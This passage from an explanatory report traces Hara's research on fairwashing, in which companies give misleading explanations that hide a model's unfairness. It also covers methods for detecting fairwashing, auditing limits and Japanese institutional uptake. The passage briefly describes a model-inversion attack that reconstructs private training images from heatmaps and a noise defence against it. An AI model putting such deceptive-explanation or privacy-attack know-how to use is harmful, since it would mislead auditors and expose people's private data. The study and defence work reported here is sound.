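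Selective explanations such as Alice's are harder to police. Hinns and colleagues gave an imaginary auditor the lender's code, settings and stated rule for choosing the best explanation. For the first ten applicants, the explanations the lender had picked to avoid mentioning sex or marital status were as good under that rule as the ones it had left out. The auditor had to look at 100 applicants to find eight for whom the lender had passed over a better explanation. This check worked only because the lender had committed to a rule. A lender that sees all the possible explanations first can often find a respectable rule that favours the one it likes. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators in each industry to fix the method, rule and random seeds beforehand, since changing the seed alone can change the explanation.

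### Does publishing this help wrongdoers?

This research could show dishonest companies how to deceive people. The 2021 paper acknowledges that they could use its methods, and its authors released their code. Hara responds that nobody can defend against deception without knowing how far it can go.

Later work mostly supports Hara. The 2021 paper ended with a guess that a dishonest explanation might match the model unusually badly for particular groups. In 2022, *Washing The Unwashable*, by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, used a similar idea in the first method for detecting fairwashed explanations. Two of those colleagues, Aïvodji and Gambs, had also worked on the fairwashing papers.

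The bank's rule list, for example, refuses 8 of the 60 men whom the model approved, but none of the 40 women it approved. It also approves 8 of the 60 women whom the model refused, but none of the men it refused. These errors go against men and in favour of women, whereas the errors of a surrogate not built to deceive should be more alike for the two groups. To make this check, the auditor needs only the explanation and the decisions that customers received. When Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated a company that knew about the detector and tried to evade it, the company could no longer get the apparent gap below ten percentage points.

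They also proved that the problem can't disappear entirely while the model is unfair. For example, a surrogate built in good faith might approve 90% of the people the model approved and 10% of those it refused, regardless of gender. It would then approve 58 men and 42 women, so the gap would look like 0.16 instead of 0.20, and the bank would seem fairer than it is. An auditor who treated every understated gap as fraud would accuse honest companies.

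The work on misleading datasets has also led to further research on both faking compliance and detecting it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), which discusses the paper by Fukuchi and colleagues, describes fairness auditing as an arms race between the two. The objection also assumes that wrongdoers need the papers, but a company that wants a convenient explanation can often pick one from those that standard tools return. Auditors, however, need to know how much such a choice can hide.

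Hara's reply is therefore a convincing case for doing the research, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because most of the defences from 2025 and 2026 depend on private reference data, a second source or access to the model's internals. Researchers can show that auditors need these things, but somebody else has to make companies provide them.

### Has anyone been caught?

One could also object that the evidence comes only from laboratory experiments. The researchers trained the unfair models themselves, mostly on a few well-known public datasets, and then played the role of the dishonest company. The 2019 paper calls its method a proof of concept meant to raise awareness. It shows that the deception is possible, but not how common it is.

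The real incidents these papers cite involve data, not explanations. Researchers found errors in data that Meta had given them through a sharing programme, and critics of a later Facebook study found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the research. Around the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what the public saw. Although these incidents don't prove that the companies meant to deceive anyone, they show that outsiders can receive a different picture from the one users get, and that outsiders find out only if they have something to compare it with.

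None of the papers reports a company caught giving a fairwashed explanation. That is only mildly reassuring, because a customer like Hara's loan applicant would have no reason to report one.

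## Who used the tutorials and what role they played in Japan

Other researchers in Japan wanted to hear Hara's warnings, and some of them worked on the same dangers. There is much less evidence that his tutorials changed what companies or officials did. Hara spoke mostly at academic events. Engineers and students may also have read his slides, which are free online, but even a high view count wouldn't prove that they used the material, because it would include people who quickly closed the page.

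### The people who invited him

The 2022 JSAI talk opened a session on "interdisciplinary approaches to privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency in AI". The conference programme lists the session's organisers as Kazuto Fukuchi of the University of Tsukuba, Hiromi Arai of the national research institute RIKEN, and Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University. Fukuchi and Arai had both written with Hara, Fukuchi about misleading datasets and Arai about fairwashing, and Kudo worked at Hara's university.

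The invitation shows that researchers working on fairness and accountability saw the reliability of explanations as part of their own subject. It is weaker evidence of demand beyond Hara's collaborators, because at least two of the organisers had done this work with him. The interdisciplinary session may have brought his warning to people who don't build models, but the programme lists only speakers and organisers, not who attended.

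### The JST project and its evaluation

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funded Hara's project on communication between models and users through the "trusted AI" area of PRESTO, a programme for individual researchers. The project's main result on explanation was the gradient cosine. Most of the rest concerned correction, in which users change how a model behaves.

The simplest way to correct a model is to retrain it with a penalty that pushes it towards what the user wants. But retraining can produce a very different model, which is why Hara worked on making decision trees more stable. Someone also has to choose the strength of the penalty, which is a hyperparameter, a setting that ordinary training doesn't determine. Engineers can tune it efficiently if they know how changing it affects the result, but calculating this usually involves inverting a very large matrix. Hara and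 Naoyuki Terashita found a way to do the calculation across many computers without using a central server or exchanging such matrices.

In JST's final evaluation, *研究課題別事後評価結果* ("Final evaluation results by research project"), the evaluators called Hara's research extremely original, predicted that it would have a very large academic and industrial impact, and described him as a leading authority on the reliability of machine learning. They also commended him for organising a session on trusted AI at a Japanese research meeting and for working with industry. They did not mention his tutorials or fairwashing.

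The evaluators credited the project with technology for two-way communication through explanation and correction, but Hara was more reserved about correction in his closing report. He wrote that he had not found a general method. His original plan, which relied on examples, didn't work, so he tried other approaches from the middle of the project onwards. The resulting methods are usable, but each works only for a particular kind of model or problem. He thought that research on unlearning, which makes a model forget particular data, might lead to something more general.

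The documented links with industry also have little to do with the tutorials. Hara names a joint project with Hitachi's research laboratory on tuning hyperparameters. It grew out of one of the earlier studies behind the JST project. The closing report lists no patents, and its main results are papers, not slides or tutorials. These papers include the 2021 fairwashing paper, although the evaluators left it out.

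The report also lists some publicity. In April 2021, Hara's institute at Osaka University put out a press release whose title asked whether explainable AI really gives appropriate grounds for its decisions. That is close to the message of his talks. Two years later, the industrial newspaper Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun covered him for something else, a method for making hierarchical clustering more stable. (Hierarchical clustering sorts data into groups within groups.)

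### Misleading explanations at RIKEN

Arai now heads RIKEN's AI Safety and Reliability Unit, where misleading explanations are still a research topic. The unit's research summary for the 2025 financial year, *AI利用における安全・信頼のための課題の検討および対処方法の開発* ("Examining problems of safety and trust in the use of AI and developing ways to deal with them"), lists the risk of faked explanations and a project to sort out the debates about explainable AI.

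This is the clearest case of Hara's work continuing at another institution, but it came about through joint research. Arai co-authored the fairwashing papers and didn't need a tutorial to learn about them. The summary cites only those papers, from 2019 and 2021, for the risk of faked explanations, so it is better evidence of lasting interest than of new findings. The topic is also a small part of the unit's work, which also covers face recognition, fact-checking and dark patterns (designs that steer users into unintended choices).

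### Yoshikawa's tutorials

Yuya Yoshikawa, a researcher at the Chiba Institute of Technology, also teaches explainable AI in Japanese. His tutorial at the JSAI conference, *解釈可能な機械学習 〜説明は人のためか〜* (2023) ("Interpretable machine learning: are explanations for people?"), is a useful comparison because Hara had spoken there a year earlier.

Most of Yoshikawa's slides explain how the methods work and how long they take to run. On the same graphics processor, for example, LIME took an average of 3.91 seconds to explain an image and GradCAM took 0.25 seconds. LIME would have been faster with fewer altered copies of the image, but the explanation might have been worse. He also covers models that produce their own explanations and training methods that improve a model's explanations.

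Yoshikawa gives four cautions on a slide near the end. An explanation may not match the model's behaviour, because a post-hoc method approximates the model with something people can read. An explanation that does match may still be hard to understand. Training a model to give better explanations can make its predictions worse. Since explanations contain information about the model's internal state, bad actors may be able to exploit them.

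The cautions about mismatch and understanding correspond to Hara's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, but Yoshikawa is more willing to treat these qualities as measurable or trainable. He lists automatic measures of faithfulness, stability, consistency and simplicity, which he notes papers often use because they are cheap. He considers it more effective, though expensive, to have people use the explanations in a real task, where one exists. If developers want to guarantee that people will understand the explanations, he advises training with examples of correct ones. Hara, by contrast, doubts that direct measurement is possible, so he relies on sanity checks.

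Hara and Yoshikawa differ most on misuse. In Hara's example, a bank deceives a loan applicant. Yoshikawa describes an attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2021. It targets private training data and can work even when the explanations are honest. Suppose an online service recognises images and returns probabilities and a heatmap for each one. The attackers send it images of the same general kind as the private ones, then train a second network to reconstruct each image from its probabilities and heatmap. If they later get the probabilities and heatmap for a private image, the second network can produce an approximation of that image.

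Yoshikawa also presents a 2022 defence that adds noise to the heatmap. One network learns to reconstruct images from noisy heatmaps, while another learns to produce noise that makes this harder. The defence could conflict with Hara's concerns, because an auditor who suspects deception wants detailed and accurate explanations, but detail also helps the attacker, and noise may make the explanation less faithful.

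Yoshikawa's reference list doesn't include Hara. Yoshikawa takes his classification of explanations from a 2020 survey by Egi in a Japanese security management journal. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that his occupation counted against him, that similar borrowers had failed to repay, or that a higher income would have got him the loan. It might also use outside knowledge, such as his employer's poor credit. The references for Yoshikawa's invited talk that December, *説明可能AI：代表的手法と最近の動向* (2023) ("Explainable AI: representative methods and recent trends"), don't include Hara either. The talk gives more space to generative AI, such as tracing a generated picture back to training images to check for copyright infringement, and its transcript has no list of cautions.

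The international research that both men read therefore better explains the overlap in their advice. People who use these methods at work were also sharing similar advice. In January 2020, before Hara's talk at NeurIPS Meetup Japan, Morishita (2020) spoke at a Tokyo meetup for users of the programming language R. His talk was titled *tidymodels+DALEXによる解釈可能な機械学習* ("Interpretable machine learning with tidymodels and DALEX"). He considered explanation methods relatively safe for debugging, where they are used to check whether a model does anything unexpected or contradicts prior knowledge. He said it was riskier to draw conclusions about how a model behaves, because each method captures only one side of its behavior.

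### Companies and officials

Japanese institutions were asking for explanations before Hara gave his talks on their reliability. Yoshikawa's slides trace the demand to April 2016, when a proposal at a G7 meeting in Kagawa called for AI systems whose behaviour people could explain and verify. They also list the Cabinet Office's principles of March 2019, which called for fair, transparent decisions and accountability for the results.

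In June 2019, JST staff led a JSAI session, *機械学習における説明可能性・公平性・安全性への工学的取り組み* (2019) ("Engineering approaches to explainability, fairness and safety in machine learning"). Fukushima, who gave the introduction, said that black-box models make it impossible to guarantee how a system will behave or to decide who is responsible after an accident. The talk on explainability centred on a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA had started in 2017. Other speakers came from the car parts maker Denso and two national research institutes, but Hara was not among the speakers.

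Public money was also available. Fukushima's slides advertise a call from NEDO, a government agency for industrial technology, that offered up to 40 million yen per project for a year of preliminary research on explainable AI. A JST call that also covered explainable AI offered up to 35 million yen for exploratory work and up to 750 million yen for projects that continued beyond that stage. Hara's JST project started more than a year later. He wasn't responsible for Japan's interest in explainable AI, but he did more than these speakers to ask whether the explanations were any good.

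Hara may have influenced industry through a ministry document, 「AIの説明」の現状とこれから ("The present and future of 'explanations of AI'"). Mitsubishi Electric cites it in a short technical note, *AIを安心して使うために 説明可能なAI* (2020) ("Explainable AI: using AI with peace of mind"). The citation lists the ministry and no individual author, so it doesn't show that the company learned anything from Hara.

The note describes four kinds of explanation: important features, important training examples, readable versions of the model, and reasons in ordinary language. The first three also appear in Hara's tutorials, but they are standard categories. The note does not warn that explanations may mislead. A cartoon contrasts a worried user of ordinary AI with a user of explainable AI who is relieved to know the reason for the answer. The loan applicant in Hara's example might have felt the same relief when told that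 her income was too low.

Government guidance is harder to connect with Hara. The current guidelines for business came out on 31 March 2026. The official overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026) ("AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2: overview"), separates the main text, on aims and principles, from an annex on putting them into practice. Developers, providers and users of AI each have their own part. The ministries' *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026) ("Changes to the AI Guidelines for Business in the 2025 financial year") mentions the spread of AI agents and AI in physical machines, and requests for more specific examples of risks and remedies.

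It is unclear whether Hara's warnings influenced these guidelines. Neither his closing report nor JST's evaluation mentions any work on government guidance. The guidelines also have limited force. Japan's AI Act has no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles in effect places duties on companies, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers explains in *日本の AI 法制* (2026) ("Japan's AI legislation"). The guidelines partly fill this gap as soft law, meaning standards that companies are expected to follow. Even a clear warning in them about fairwashing would not by itself create a penalty for a bank that gave a misleading explanation.

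People who work on AI quality have encountered a related problem. In November 2024, Ryuichi Ogawa of Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency gave a short talk, *「説明」はAI品質として管理できるか* (2024) ("Can 'explanation' be managed as AI quality?"). His slides are on the website of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, one of the bodies behind Japan's AI quality guidelines. He used "explanation" broadly, to include what a vendor tells customers about a product. He reported that more explanation doesn't always improve understanding, and that some explanations may lead users to stop trying to understand and do whatever the AI tells them.

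An explanation could have this effect even if it were faithful, plausible and honest, so Hara's tests wouldn't catch it. Ogawa credits the point to an international conference on human-computer interaction and doesn't mention Hara. He asked his audience how to measure whether an explanation is good, which suggests that there was no settled method for quality managers to adopt. He and Shigeyoshi Shima took the question to the JSAI conference the following year, as Ogawa and Shima (2025), in *Can 'Explanation' be managed as AI quality?*
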